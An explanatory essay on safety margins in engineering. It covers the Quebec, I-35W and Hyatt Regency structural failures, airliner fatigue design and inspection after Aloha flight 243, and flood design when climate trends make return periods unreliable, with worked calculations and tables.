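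The Quebec Bridge, which was to have the longest span in the world, collapsed into the St Lawrence River during construction on 29 August 1907. Brady, in *The Quebec Bridge collapse*, gives the death toll as 75. The consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, was one of the most respected bridge engineers in North America. In 1900 he had recommended lengthening the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, because piers closer to the shore would be quicker to build and less exposed to ice.

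Cooper allowed stresses of up to 24,000 psi under extreme loads. According to the Royal Commission's *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908), nobody could safely expect the main compression members to withstand more than 32,000 psi. The intended safety factor was therefore only 1.33, and two mistakes reduced it further.

The designers estimated the bridge's weight early in the design and did not recalculate it from the finished drawings, although the specification required the estimate to be at least as high as the real weight. The bridge's own weight caused about two-thirds of the stress in its main members. The true weight raised the total stress by nearly 10%, which would have lowered the safety factor from 1.33 to about 1.2. Cooper learned of the error in February 1906, after the factory had made much of the steelwork. He judged that the bridge was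 still safe and let the work continue.

The other, worse mistake was in the latticing of the bridge's lower chords, the long members along its bottom edge. Each chord consisted of four steel ribs side by side, joined by light diagonal bars, the latticing, so that they would act as one thick column and not buckle separately. The chord that failed first had 781 square inches of steel, but it had the same latticing as a chord with 301. Peter Szlapka, the designing engineer at the Phoenix Bridge Company, had adapted a textbook method to size the bars. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) explains that the same method could have given bars with up to ten times the area. The chord gave way at three-quarters of its maximum permitted working load.

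After the collapse, engineers tested two models of the chord. In the first, the latticing rivets sheared without warning when the testing machine showed about 26,800 psi. The second, with much stronger latticing, reached 37,000 psi before the ribs themselves buckled.

Experts disagreed about whether Szlapka could have calculated the right size. The Commission thought the profession did not understand large steel columns well enough to do so. C. C. Schneider, the government's consultant, insisted that engineers could calculate the forces in latticing accurately enough to make it safe. Either way, engineers knew that columns buckle, and Szlapka's company had a machine that could have tested the design.

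The Commission recommended a higher safety factor as part of its remedy. It wanted no compression member in a major public structure to carry more than half its breaking stress, and it accepted that a safe bridge would need considerably more metal until engineers knew more. It also advised that several engineers review the unproven features of any entirely new design. Brady links the disaster's aftermath to the founding of the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), which later wrote standards for steel buildings.

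A century later, the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis fell because of undersized gusset plates, the flat steel plates that join the members of a truss. NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008) identifies 24 plates, each half an inch thick, that provided about half the resistance the design required.

The designers had calculated the forces in the main truss correctly. Nobody could find their final calculations for the plates, but a former employee had kept some preliminary ones. These included the forces along the top and bottom of the truss but left out those from its diagonals. The plates at the joints that failed had the same thickness as in those calculations. A higher safety factor in the code would not have corrected this mistake, because the designers would have applied it to only some of the forces.

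The safety factor still helped keep the bridge standing for 40 years. Designers keep stresses well below the point at which steel yields, so plates with half their intended resistance could still support everyday traffic. Because the plates held, nobody noticed the mistake as the bridge became heavier. A renovation in 1977 thickened the deck, and another in 1998 added a median barrier, new railings and an anti-icing system. In 1979 and 1995, engineers reassessed how much load the bridge could carry, but the usual guidance for such ratings left out gusset plates.

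On 1 August 2007, a contractor placed sand, gravel and equipment on the main span of the I-35W bridge for repaving work. The sand alone weighed 99 tons, according to Truckinginfo's *NTSB Says Design Flaw Caused I-35W Bridge Collapse*. The bridge fell that evening, killing 13 people and injuring 145.

In January 2008 the NTSB recommended that owners of steel truss bridges with no second load path calculate the load on every structural element, including the gusset plates, before making any change that might significantly increase stresses. The Federal Highway Administration issued similar advice. ENR's *NTSB Cites Gussets and Loads in Collapse* reports that the US transportation secretary also ordered the agency to work with states on better quality control in bridge design. The NTSB describes deficient gusset plates on other bridges in Minnesota and Ohio, so the problem was not confined to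 one design.

### A change made after the check

Two walkways crossed the atrium of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, one directly above the other. In the original design, long steel rods hung from the roof and passed through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway below. Each walkway rested on its own nuts, so the nuts under the upper walkway supported only that walkway. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway hung from the beams of the upper walkway, whose connections had to support both.

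On 17 July 1981 the walkways fell onto a crowded dance. SGH, an engineering firm that investigated for an insurer, gives the final death toll as 114. Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982), in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, estimated the loads from the weight of the debris and a videotape of the crowd. They measured the strength of the connections by testing replicas and a beam from the wreckage. Their results are in kips, or thousands of pounds:

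| Load or strength of one connection | Original design | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Strength expected under the building code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Strength estimated from tests | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Estimated strength divided by design load | 1.01 | 0.46 |
| Estimated highest load on the evening of the collapse | 11.5 | 21.4 |

The city's code, which relied on the AISC standard, implied a safety factor of about 5/3. As originally designed, the connections were far too weak to meet the code but would probably have survived that evening. With the change, they could barely support the empty walkways. They held for about a year, then failed under only 53% of the load that the code required designers to assume.

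The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed. *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* dates the design change to early 1979 and says the fabricator and the structural engineers disagreed about telephone calls concerning it. Missouri later revoked the licences of the two engineers in charge, which made it harder for structural engineers to argue that a connection was the fabricator's responsibility.

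### How much a higher factor could prevent

These are famous cases and not a random sample of structural failures. But Ren and colleagues reported that human error causes 60% to 90% of all failures. If that is right, even a higher safety factor that prevented all the others would reduce the total by only 10% to 40%.

A higher factor would also prevent some failures that begin with small mistakes, but these mistakes were large. The I-35W plates needed about twice their actual strength to meet the design requirement, and the Hyatt connections needed about 3.7 times theirs. A code that applied such factors to everything would be extremely wasteful.

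### Redundancy, checking and testing

Redundancy means that if one part fails, other parts can carry its load. Suppose each of two bars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in a year. If a bridge needs both bars, its risk of collapse that year is about 2 in 1,000. If either bar can support the bridge alone and the breaks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1 in a million.

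To achieve this, each bar must be strong enough to carry double its usual load, and briefly more than double, because the extra load arrives suddenly. Redundancy therefore depends on margin. The upper Hyatt walkway hung from six connections. If one had failed, the other five would have had to carry an average of 20% more. Connections that met the code could have done that easily, but those built had no spare strength, and Marshall and colleagues concluded that the failure of any one would have brought down the whole system.

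Redundancy is less useful when parts share a fault. Two bars of the same steel in the same damp joint may crack at about the same time, and a spare gusset plate sized by the same faulty calculation would also be too thin.

Independent checking is the main defence against calculation errors, but it works only if the checker starts from different information. Cooper checked Szlapka's figures for the weight of the Quebec Bridge by adding up the loads at each joint and comparing the sum with Szlapka's own estimate of the total. This could catch an arithmetic error, but not an estimate that was too low from the start. The Commission found that Cooper had too few staff to examine the theories behind the design, and that his reputation gave everyone else "a false feeling of security".

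Reputation also discouraged checking at Tacoma. The federal board thought the agencies that funded the bridge were entirely justified in trusting its consultants because of their experience. That may be fair to the agencies, but the same kind of trust had failed at Quebec 33 years earlier. At Minneapolis, the NTSB lists inadequate design review by state and federal officials among the contributing causes. Approval by several people is weak evidence of safety unless at least one of them has redone the calculation.

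Tests of new structural forms can reveal problems that no one would think to check by calculation. The first model of the Quebec chord failed less than a day after engineers began to load it, which suggests that the designers could have found the weakness quickly. But a test has to load the part that might fail. The Commission warned that a column pressed straight along its axis puts little force on its latticing, so it could pass a test and then fail in a bridge, where the load is usually at a slight angle.

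### Does success lead designers too far?

In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), the engineers P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker argued that success can lead to failure, because designers take a form that works and make it longer and lighter until an effect that was unimportant in smaller structures destroys one. Their cases included the Quebec and Tacoma Narrows bridges. The engineer Henry Petroski popularised the argument and pointed out that major bridge failures of this kind had occurred about 30 years apart, roughly the time one generation of designers takes to replace another.

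The Quebec inquiry supports the main argument. Engineers of the time permitted the same stress in compression as in tension. The Commission acknowledged that this practice had been completely successful, but suspected that it had worked only because earlier bridges rarely stressed their steel much beyond half its elastic limit, the point at which it starts to deform permanently. Cooper's higher stresses removed that unplanned reserve. At Tacoma, the designer Leon Moisseiff applied an established theory of suspension bridges to a longer, narrower and lighter deck than anyone had built with it before. Fairbairn had described something similar in the 1860s, when contractors copied the successful Conway and Britannia bridges but made theirs far weaker.

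The 30-year interval is less convincing, because it rests on a handful of failures selected afterwards. The argument also does not explain every collapse. The Hyatt walkways and the I-35W bridge failed because their engineers had not done calculations that were already routine, not because the structures were unusually large or daring.

A large step beyond earlier designs does not have to end in failure, either. The Forth Bridge in Scotland, finished 17 years before the Quebec collapse, was the only earlier cantilever bridge with a comparable span. Its engineers could not load their steel to more than a quarter of its tensile strength, a safety factor of 4, whereas Quebec's extreme stress was about 40% of its steel's strength, a factor of about 2.5. The Forth Bridge was still considerably lighter per foot, even though its engineers designed it for several times the wind load. It carried only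 about half the train load, and they used stronger steel and solid compression members that did not depend on latticing.

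## Fatigue, inspection and limits on service life in aircraft

An airliner can pass its ultimate-load test and still break from fatigue years later under an ordinary load. After enough flights, tiny cracks form, often at a rivet hole, a scratch or a corrosion pit, and each further flight lengthens them slightly. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011), the structure stays practically as strong as new while cracks are forming, which usually takes a long time. Once they start to grow, its strength falls until it no longer meets the legal minimum. An aircraft halfway through its life may therefore have lost no strength, so its good record is a poor guide to how many flights it has left.

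### Safe life

The oldest way to allow for fatigue is to retire parts early. The manufacturer tests a specimen until it fails, then divides its life by a safety factor. The factor has to be large because fatigue life varies much more than strength does. Owners scrap the part when it reaches that limit, whatever its condition. The US Air Force used this method for the KC-135's wing.

According to TU Delft's *Design philosophies*, safe life worked fairly well at first because most aircraft, especially military ones, were retired for other reasons before they wore out. It became less dependable as operators kept aircraft for longer and designers adopted stronger alloys, some of which resisted fatigue poorly. It is also wasteful, because a limit low enough to protect the weakest part in the fleet means scrapping most of the others while they are still in good condition.

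Manufacturers still use safe life for parts that inspectors cannot usefully examine, but the calculated life is valid only if the part is as sound as the one tested. On the Airbus A320 family, one of the ribs that support the main landing gear is a safe-life part. Airways (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FAA ordered repeated inspections of this rib on certain aircraft because a supplier had left tool marks inside the rib's lugs while removing bushings. The FAA warned that fatigue could make the landing gear collapse.

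### Fail-safe

From March 1956, US rules allowed manufacturers to assume that parts would crack, provided the structure kept a specified strength after one member had failed. Most large airliners certified in the 1960s and 1970s followed this fail-safe approach. It was cheaper because owners could keep parts in service longer. But it depended on somebody noticing the broken member during normal maintenance, and the rules did not require manufacturers to work out how likely that was or how long the remaining members would last.

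Fail-safe structures offer the least protection when they are old, because the parts next to a broken one may be cracked too. A bad repair can also reduce that protection. The FAA's accident history *Boeing 737-200* describes a Japan Airlines 747 whose rear pressure bulkhead burst in 1985, several years after an improper repair. Undetected fatigue cracks had made the fail-safe design ineffective, and 520 of the 524 people on board died.

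### Damage tolerance

The United States dropped the fail-safe option in October 1978. Since then, manufacturers have had to assume that a structure contains flaws from its first day, calculate how fast they will grow, and specify inspections that will find them in time. Safe life remains a fallback where this is impractical.

The calculation usually starts from a formula known as the Paris law:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

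Here a is the length of the crack and N is the number of flights, so da/dN is the growth per flight. ΔK is the difference between the highest and lowest stress intensity at the crack's tip during each flight. Engineers find C and m by testing samples of the metal. If m is 3, doubling the stress makes a crack of a given length grow eight times as fast.

Suppose that each flight raises the stress in a cabin's aluminium skin from zero to 100 megapascals (MPa), and that inspectors can reliably find a crack 10 mm long. Assume also that m is 3, that C is 10⁻¹⁰ with lengths in metres and stresses in MPa, and that the fracture toughness is 40 MPa√m. For the simplest crack shape, the stress intensity is 100√(πa), which reaches 40 at a length of 0.051 m, or 51 mm. Adding up the growth between the two lengths gives the number of flights available for finding the crack:

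N = 2 / (C × π^1.5 × 100³) × (1/√0.010 − 1/√0.051)

= 3,592 × (10 − 4.43) ≈ 20,000 flights

| Crack length | Growth per flight, in thousandths of a millimetre | Flights left before the skin breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.6 | 20,000 |
| 20 mm | 1.6 | 9,500 |
| 40 mm | 4.5 | 2,000 |
| 51 mm | 6.4 | 0 |

If inspections were 20,000 flights apart, a crack slightly too short to find at one would be about to break the skin by the next. An interval of 10,000 flights gives inspectors two chances to find the crack, and 6,500 gives them three. If each inspection misses one crack in ten, two in a row will miss one in 100 and three will miss one in 1,000. This assumes the misses are independent, which they are not if a mechanic repeats a faulty technique or if another layer of metal hides the crack.

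Cracks grow slowly while they are short, so better inspection helps more here than tougher metal. If inspectors could find a 5 mm crack, they would have about 35,000 flights in which to catch it, whereas doubling the toughness of the skin would give them only 28,000. A stress only 10% higher would reduce the 20,000 flights to fewer than 14,000, and inspecting every 10,000 flights would no longer guarantee a second chance to find the crack.

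Regulators also require the cracked structure to withstand higher loads than those of an ordinary flight. If the skin had to survive 120 MPa, the critical crack length would fall to 35 mm, but inspectors would still have nearly 17,000 flights to find the crack, because it grows quickly over the last few millimetres.

### Aloha Airlines flight 243

Airliners already in service had not been designed for damage tolerance, so manufacturers drew up extra inspections for eleven older models. The programme for the Boeing 737 was due to take effect by November 1985. It left out structure where engineers expected damage to be obvious, including most of the cabin's thin skin. They expected a long crack in the skin to turn when it met a reinforcing strip, called a tear strap, and open a flap that would let the air out safely. Several tests and the fleet's record seemed to confirm this. The design was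 supposed to keep any damage shorter than two frame spacings, or about 40 inches, according to *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*.

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 lost 18 feet of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, and eight people suffered serious injuries, but the crew landed the plane on Maui. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours of flying, an average of 24 minutes each.

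The roof failed along a joint where one skin panel overlapped the next by about three inches. Boeing had designed the glue between the panels to carry the load from cabin pressure, with three rows of rivets as fasteners. The glue was hard to apply properly, and in some places it never stuck. Moisture got in and corroded the joint, which loosened more of the glue and transferred the load to the rivets. The rivet holes had sharp edges that concentrated the stress, and cracks grew from many neighbouring holes at once.

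A calculation for one crack does not predict this. Suppose the skin in the worked example has rivet holes 4 mm wide, with centres 25 mm apart, and an 8 mm crack on each side of every hole. No crack is long enough for inspectors to find reliably, but only 5 mm of sound metal remains between the cracks from neighbouring holes. If those strips break along ten rivets, the skin suddenly has a crack about 250 mm long, nearly five times the critical length. The tear straps were not dependable either. Operators had been reporting since 1974 that some had come unglued.

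The NTSB mainly blamed Aloha's maintenance. The airline did its major check every 15,000 flight hours, compared with the 20,000 Boeing recommended, but its flights were so short that it made about twice as many per hour as Boeing had assumed. Cabin cracks grow mainly with the number of flights, so Aloha's interval allowed about 50% more flights between checks than Boeing's. The airline also split the check into 52 parts, and mechanics did some of them overnight on aircraft that had to fly the next morning.

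The inspections also had gaps. In 1987 the FAA ordered airlines to examine only one pair of joints, although Boeing's bulletin covered several others and operators had already found cracks in some of those. The Aloha roof failed at a joint the order left out. At a joint the order did include, investigators found cracks that the required inspection should have detected. A passenger had seen a crack in the cabin while boarding but did not tell the crew.

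Better maintenance might well have saved this aircraft, but the same kind of damage later appeared in other aircraft. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) lists a hidden 20-inch crack in a Boeing 727 in 1998 and a DC-9 that lost cabin pressure at 25,000 feet in 2003. People often found such cracks by luck, for instance while stripping paint. The FAA issued about 100 safety orders on the problem after 1988. Most initially required inspections, and the agency later had to widen them or require modifications.

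### An approval that expires

Widespread fatigue damage is the FAA's term for cracks in so many places that the structure no longer has its required strength. The cracks start too small to find reliably and can then join before the next inspection. In 2010 the FAA therefore introduced a limit of validity, which is the number of flights, flight hours or both up to which the manufacturer has shown that widespread damage is unlikely. Airlines may not fly an aircraft beyond this limit unless the FAA approves a longer one. The FAA reasoned that engineers understand how a structure fatigues only as far as their tests and analysis go.

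To set the limit, a manufacturer identifies the vulnerable areas and estimates, for each one, when half the fleet would have widespread damage if nobody intervened. The FAA suggests dividing that time by 3 to decide when inspections should start and by 2 to decide when owners should modify or replace the structure. If inspections cannot reliably find the cracks, owners should make the modification when inspections would have started.

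Suppose a joint would have widespread damage in half the fleet at 90,000 flights. With a limit of 28,000 flights, owners would not have to do anything about the joint. With a limit of 40,000, they would have to start inspecting it at 30,000, and with a limit of 60,000, they would also have to modify it at 45,000. The manufacturer can choose any of these limits, partly on economic grounds, as long as it can show that the aircraft will stay free of widespread damage.

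The FAA can approve a new model's design before fatigue testing is complete. Until the tests are finished, no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has simulated. If the test airframe has completed 30,000 simulated flights, each aircraft can make up to 15,000, and the manufacturer can raise this limit as the test continues.

Anyone can apply to extend a limit, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR Part 26* treats an extension as a major design change. The applicant has to provide the same kind of evidence as for the original limit. This may mean fatigue-testing a whole airframe again, and the FAA advises allowing about four years for the work. Engineers can also take apart old aircraft to look for cracks. Without this evidence, the aircraft has to stop flying when it reaches the limit, even if inspectors have found nothing wrong.

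Some airlines objected that widespread damage had not directly caused a catastrophic accident since Aloha, and that it was only one factor in that accident. The FAA correctly replied that aircraft had suffered several major structural failures in flight, but all the deaths on its list after 1988 were aboard firefighting aircraft, which are used very differently from airliners. The agency had a better argument in the number of aircraft already flying beyond their planned service life, where there was less evidence about the risk.

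The FAA expected the rule to force only one aircraft into retirement in 20 years, at a present-value cost of $3.6 million, and to save $4.8 million by reducing the number of emergency orders. The cost was low partly because some manufacturers planned to set limits 33% to 180% above their original design goals. Because the limit grounds so few aircraft, its main effect is to make manufacturers collect evidence and state which inspections the limit depends on before aircraft reach it. The FAA also dropped its plan to make manufacturers assess most repairs and alterations for widespread damage, so the limit mainly covers the aircraft as designed. Other rules do require inspections of repairs.

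Default limits apply to some old models that the FAA excused from the full evaluation. *14 CFR Part 121* sets the limit at 20,000 flights for the Boeing 707 and 30,000 for the Boeing 720. Regulators can also tighten the requirements for aircraft in service. Since 3 June 2026, the FAA (2026) has required operators of certain Boeing 757s to add new or more restrictive limitations to their maintenance programmes, more than 20 years after Boeing built the last 757.

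A limit on widespread damage gives little protection against a crack in one critical part, so inspectors still have to find such cracks. In November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo jet tore away during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed 15 people, including the three pilots, according to Aviation Week. The NTSB describes the engine's rear mount as two separate fittings bolted together, but the lugs of both broke. FreightWaves' *NTSB links fatigue cracks to fatal crash of UPS cargo jet* reports that the aircraft had made 21,043 flights and that a detailed inspection of the lugs was not due until 29,200.

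The interval was therefore much too long for this aircraft. By 2011 Boeing already knew of four failures, on three aircraft, of a part that helps secure the MD-11's engines, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company had concluded that such a failure would not endanger a flight, much as engineers had once expected a crack in the 737's skin to end in a harmless flap.

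## Design for loads that change with the climate

An ageing aircraft gets weaker while its loads stay much the same. A flood wall may face bigger floods over time, even if its concrete is as sound as when it was poured.

### Return periods and lifetime risk

Engineers describe a rare flood, storm or gale by its return period. In any one year, there is a 1% chance of a flood bigger than the 100-year flood. The name wrongly suggests that such floods come about a century apart, when two can easily come in the same decade. If the return period is T years and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one bigger flood in n years is:

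lifetime risk = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

A wall built for the 100-year flood and used for 50 years therefore has a lifetime risk of 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%.

| Wall built for | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 50 years | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-year flood | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 100-year flood | 10% | 39.5% | 63% |
| 1,000-year flood | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10,000-year flood | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |

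Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, give Dutch dikes as an example of design for the 10,000-year flood. Because nobody has measured river levels for 10,000 years, engineers take the highest flood of each year on record, fit a probability distribution to these values, and use it to estimate the size of floods rarer than any on record.

This works only if the distribution stays the same, an assumption that hydrologists call stationarity. Emil Gumbel, who helped develop the statistics of extremes, warned about this assumption in 1941. CHANCE's *Quantifying the Risk of Extreme Events Under Climate Change* quotes him as saying that the theory assumes no systematic change of climate and no important change in the river basin, either during the period of record or in the years ahead.

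If the probability does change, each year needs its own value, p₁ for the first year, p₂ for the second and so on:

lifetime risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If the yearly chance of a flood higher than the wall rises steadily from 1% to 3% over 50 years, the lifetime risk is about 64%, the same as for a wall built for the 50-year flood in an unchanging climate. Most of the extra risk comes in the later years, with a 31% chance of such a flood in the first 25 years and a 47% chance in the next 25. To keep the lifetime risk at 39.5%, the designers would have to build for today's 200-year flood, assuming its probability also triples.

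### Is stationarity dead?

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues argued in *Stationarity is dead* (2008) that climate change had become too large and widespread for water planners to keep assuming stationarity by default. This mattered because, by their account, the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of which would be in use for decades.

Climate change is only one reason floods change. *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk* (Salas and Obeysekera, 2013) also lists urban growth, which sends rain into rivers faster, and natural climate cycles that last for decades. Rootzén and Katz cite research that found rare floods growing severalfold from one decade to another in many parts of the United States, for a mixture of reasons that are hard to separate. They also cite a study of American rivers that found no strong evidence of a trend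 due to global climate change once other effects had been removed.

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) replied in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards* that stationarity is a property of models, so changes in the world cannot make it obsolete. Adding a trend to a model means estimating more quantities from the same data. The model's estimates therefore scatter more, and although the right trend reduces their bias, a wrong one increases it. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis would include a trend only if engineers know what is causing it and can predict how it will continue. They accept, for example, a trend based on records of how much of a river basin people have built over.

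They would treat change that nobody can predict as extra randomness. In one of their examples, a quantity varies around its mean with a standard deviation of σX, and the mean itself varies at random with a standard deviation of σZ. The result is still stationary, but its standard deviation rises to √(σX² + σZ²). This is sensible for change that could go in either direction, but less suitable when the direction is known, because it widens the distribution without moving its centre.

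In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) reworked three published examples, from Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey, and added confidence intervals to the estimates. They concluded that a trend fitted to one river's records, without a known cause, may not improve predictions of extreme floods. In such cases they recommend keeping a stationary model and allowing for the tendency of wet years to cluster, because clusters can look like trends. According to the abstract of *Risks from dismissing stationarity*, local trends are common in long records but eventually reverse.

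### Testing the argument on one rainfall record

Designers need one number, such as the rainfall a drain must carry, so models should be compared by how close they get to it. Rootzén and Katz give enough detail to do this for Manjimup in Western Australia, where winters have been getting drier. They used the heaviest daily rainfall of each winter from 1930 to 2004 and found that the typical value was falling by 0.17 mm a year, with a standard error of 0.05 mm. If the trend continues, there is a 5% chance that the heaviest daily winter rainfall between 2011 and 2060 will exceed 121 mm, an estimate with a standard error of 36 mm.

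The middle of the design period comes about 68 years after the middle of the records. Over that time, the trend lowers the estimate by about 12 mm, while uncertainty about the trend adds an error of only about 3 mm. If the trend is real and continues, a designer would do slightly better to include it. But the choice makes little difference here, because nearly all of the 36 mm comes from uncertainty about how severe the rarest storms are, and a stationary model has the same uncertainty.

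The sceptics are right about short records. If only the last 25 years of records existed, the standard error of the trend would be about five times as large, and estimating the trend would add an error of about 11 mm, compared with about 7 mm for ignoring it. With long records, the more serious danger is that the trend will stop or speed up, which no amount of past data can rule out.

The direction of the trend also matters. At Manjimup, a designer who trusts the drying trend will build a smaller drain, which will be too small if the drying stops. If a designer instead trusts a rising trend that later stops, the only loss is some wasted money. Leaving out a doubtful downward trend is therefore safer, although statistically the two cases are the same.

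In practice, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management* reports that Milly and colleagues also thought models could never replace observations. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, suggest adjusting past observations to future conditions before fitting a stationary model to them. For example, if a town has paved over half a valley, engineers can raise the old flood records to the levels the same storms would cause today.

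British flood practice already allows for change where its cause is clear. *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding* explains that estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surges all assume stationarity, and that only average sea level is routinely allowed to change. A companion report, *Recommendations for future research and practice on non-stationarity in UK flooding*, calls for a practical way to account for non-stationarity in rivers, including those without gauges, with less uncertainty than fitting a trend at a single site.

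### What could replace the return period

In a stationary climate, a 100-year flood happens once in 100 years on average, the average wait for one is 100 years, and its yearly probability is 1%. When the yearly probability changes over time, these descriptions are no longer equivalent, and designers have to choose which to use. *Hydrologic Designs for Extreme Events under Nonstationarity* (2020) covers the expected number of events, the expected waiting time and the risk as possible replacements for the return period.

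The first method sets the design level so that the expected number of floods that exceed it during the structure's life is one. The wall whose yearly risk rises from 1% to 3% meets this rule because its yearly probabilities average 2% and add up to one over 50 years. Rootzén and Katz object that the rule always leads to a lifetime risk of about 63%, far too high for a dike that protects a city.

The second method uses the average wait until a flood exceeds the design level:

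expected wait = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …

The sum continues indefinitely, so it depends on floods that will happen long after the structure is gone. Rootzén and Katz show this with a hypothetical dike in use from 2015 to 2064. The typical yearly high water and its spread both start at 1 m and grow by 2 mm a year. If the dike is 11.5 m high, the expected wait for a flood above that height is 251 years if the growth continues forever and 788 years if it stops in 2064. The risk of such a flood during the dike's working life is 5% in both cases.

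Rootzén and Katz therefore prefer to specify the years of service and the acceptable risk over those years, then calculate the flood level that gives this risk. They call it the design life level. For 2015 to 2064 and a risk of 5%, it is 11.5 m. A designer who expected the climate to stay as it was in 2015 would build for the 975-year flood, which is 10.9 m.

| Dike in use | Height for a 5% risk | Risk if the dike is only 10.9 m high |
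|---|---|---|
| In an unchanging 2015 climate, for 50 years | 10.9 m | 5% |
| 2015–2064 | 11.5 m | 6.5% |
| 2065–2114 | 12.6 m | 10% |

In this example, ignoring the trend does fairly little harm to the first dike but doubles the risk to the second.

An acceptable lifetime risk can also include a dangerous final decade, because low risk in the early years offsets high risk at the end. Rootzén and Katz offer a variant that limits the risk in the worst single year. To keep that risk below 1 in 1,000, the first dike would have to be 12.0 m high. This variant better protects people who move in behind the dike near the end of its life, since they would bear the higher risk without having had the safer years.

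The reliability of both versions depends on the forecast they use. Rare events are already hard to estimate, and designers must also choose the shape of the trend. If they use a climate model, they must choose its settings and a scenario for future emissions too. Rootzén and Katz suggest varying these assumptions and designing for a smaller calculated risk if the result changes a lot, though they admit they have no rule for how much smaller.

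### Fixed uplifts

British flood guidance is simpler, in that designers add a percentage to today's estimate of rainfall or river flow, with higher percentages for later dates. A drain designer doesn't need to fit a trend, because specialists have already turned climate projections into a table. Engineers on neighbouring sites will also make the same allowance.

The imaginary dike's height has to increase by about 5.5% for the first period and 15.5% for the second. These percentages are nearly the same whether the acceptable risk is 5% or 1%, because typical and extreme water levels grow in proportion. A single uplift for each period would therefore suit both an ordinary dike and a very safe one. If the worst storms grew faster than ordinary ones, an uplift based on ordinary storms would be too low for the structures that most need protection.

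Rootzén and Katz mention a similar proposal to keep the stationary estimate and multiply it by a safety factor. They prefer to calculate the risk explicitly because they expect climate trends to accelerate. A designer also cannot tell from an uplift percentage what risk remains. An uplift is still reasonable for small projects, where a separate climate study might cost more than a slightly larger pipe.

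### Designs that can be raised later

Designers can also avoid relying on a distant forecast by building for the next few decades and making the structure easy to strengthen later. Rootzén and Katz recommend planning for this at the design stage.

Suppose a town needs a dike for the next 100 years, and building it to 12.6 m now would cost €10 million more than building it to 11.5 m. The town could instead build to 11.5 m with a wider base, for an extra €2 million, and spend €13 million raising the dike in 2065. If its savings earn 3% a year above inflation, it needs to set aside about €3 million today for the later work. The extra cost is then about €5 million in today's money, half that of building to 12.6 m now. The town can also postpone or cancel the later work if the water rises more slowly than expected, and the wider base makes it cheaper to go above 12.6 m if the water rises faster.

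The plan depends on somebody measuring the water and paying for the work decades later. If nobody raises the dike, its risk from 2065 to 2114 will be about 8% instead of 5%. That may be tolerable, but the delay would be more dangerous if water levels were rising faster.

This approach suits dikes and sea walls, which engineers can raise without taking them out of use. It is less useful for a drain under a motorway. Enlarging the drain means digging up the road, so installing a bigger pipe at the start usually makes more sense. *Optimal design of flood defence systems in a changing climate* (Voortman and Vrijling, 2004) presents a method for comparing coastal protection strategies by their risk under several climate scenarios. The method can account for how uncertain each scenario is.

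### American practice in 2026

Drains, culverts and floodplain rules in the United States rely on rainfall estimates from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The current standard, Atlas 14, assumes stationarity, meaning that the likelihood of extreme rainfall does not change over time. NOAA has published it region by region since 2004, largely when states and agencies paid for it, so some estimates are much older than others. In February 2020, five northwestern states were still using figures from 1961, according to the Water Environment Federation's *A look at the U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration*. Idaho, Montana and Wyoming received a new volume in 2024. NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) lists no volume for Washington or Oregon.

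Its replacement, Atlas 15, will cover the whole country and allow for change over time. According to NOAA, the first of two volumes estimates present-day rainfall from historical records and their trends, and the second uses climate models to project those estimates as far as 2100.

In 2025, the Trump administration paused the Atlas 15 project's contracts for about a month, according to *After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers. In June 2025, Smith told floodplain managers in West Virginia that the full release would contain only one volume, without the projections (*NOAA Atlas 15 Overview*, 2025). NOAA later confirmed that it would produce both volumes. In ASCE's *Good news for engineers* (2025), the geologist Dan Walker welcomed the decision as a move away from designs based entirely on historical observations. In its May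 2026 progress report, NOAA expected preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states by September 2026. These must go through public review before they can replace Atlas 14.

Smith reports that the new estimates differ from Atlas 14 by up to 20% for the heaviest hour of rain in a 100-year storm. Some are higher and some are lower, so the older values do not understate today's risk in every location. Part of the difference may come from newer records and better methods.

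If every storm is 20% heavier than the old estimate, a drain's risk of overflowing rises by much more than 20%. With the kind of rainfall distribution that Rootzén and Katz fitted at Manjimup, a drain built for the 100-year storm could then cope only with the 37-year storm. The chance that it will overflow at least once in 50 years would rise from 39.5% to about 75%.

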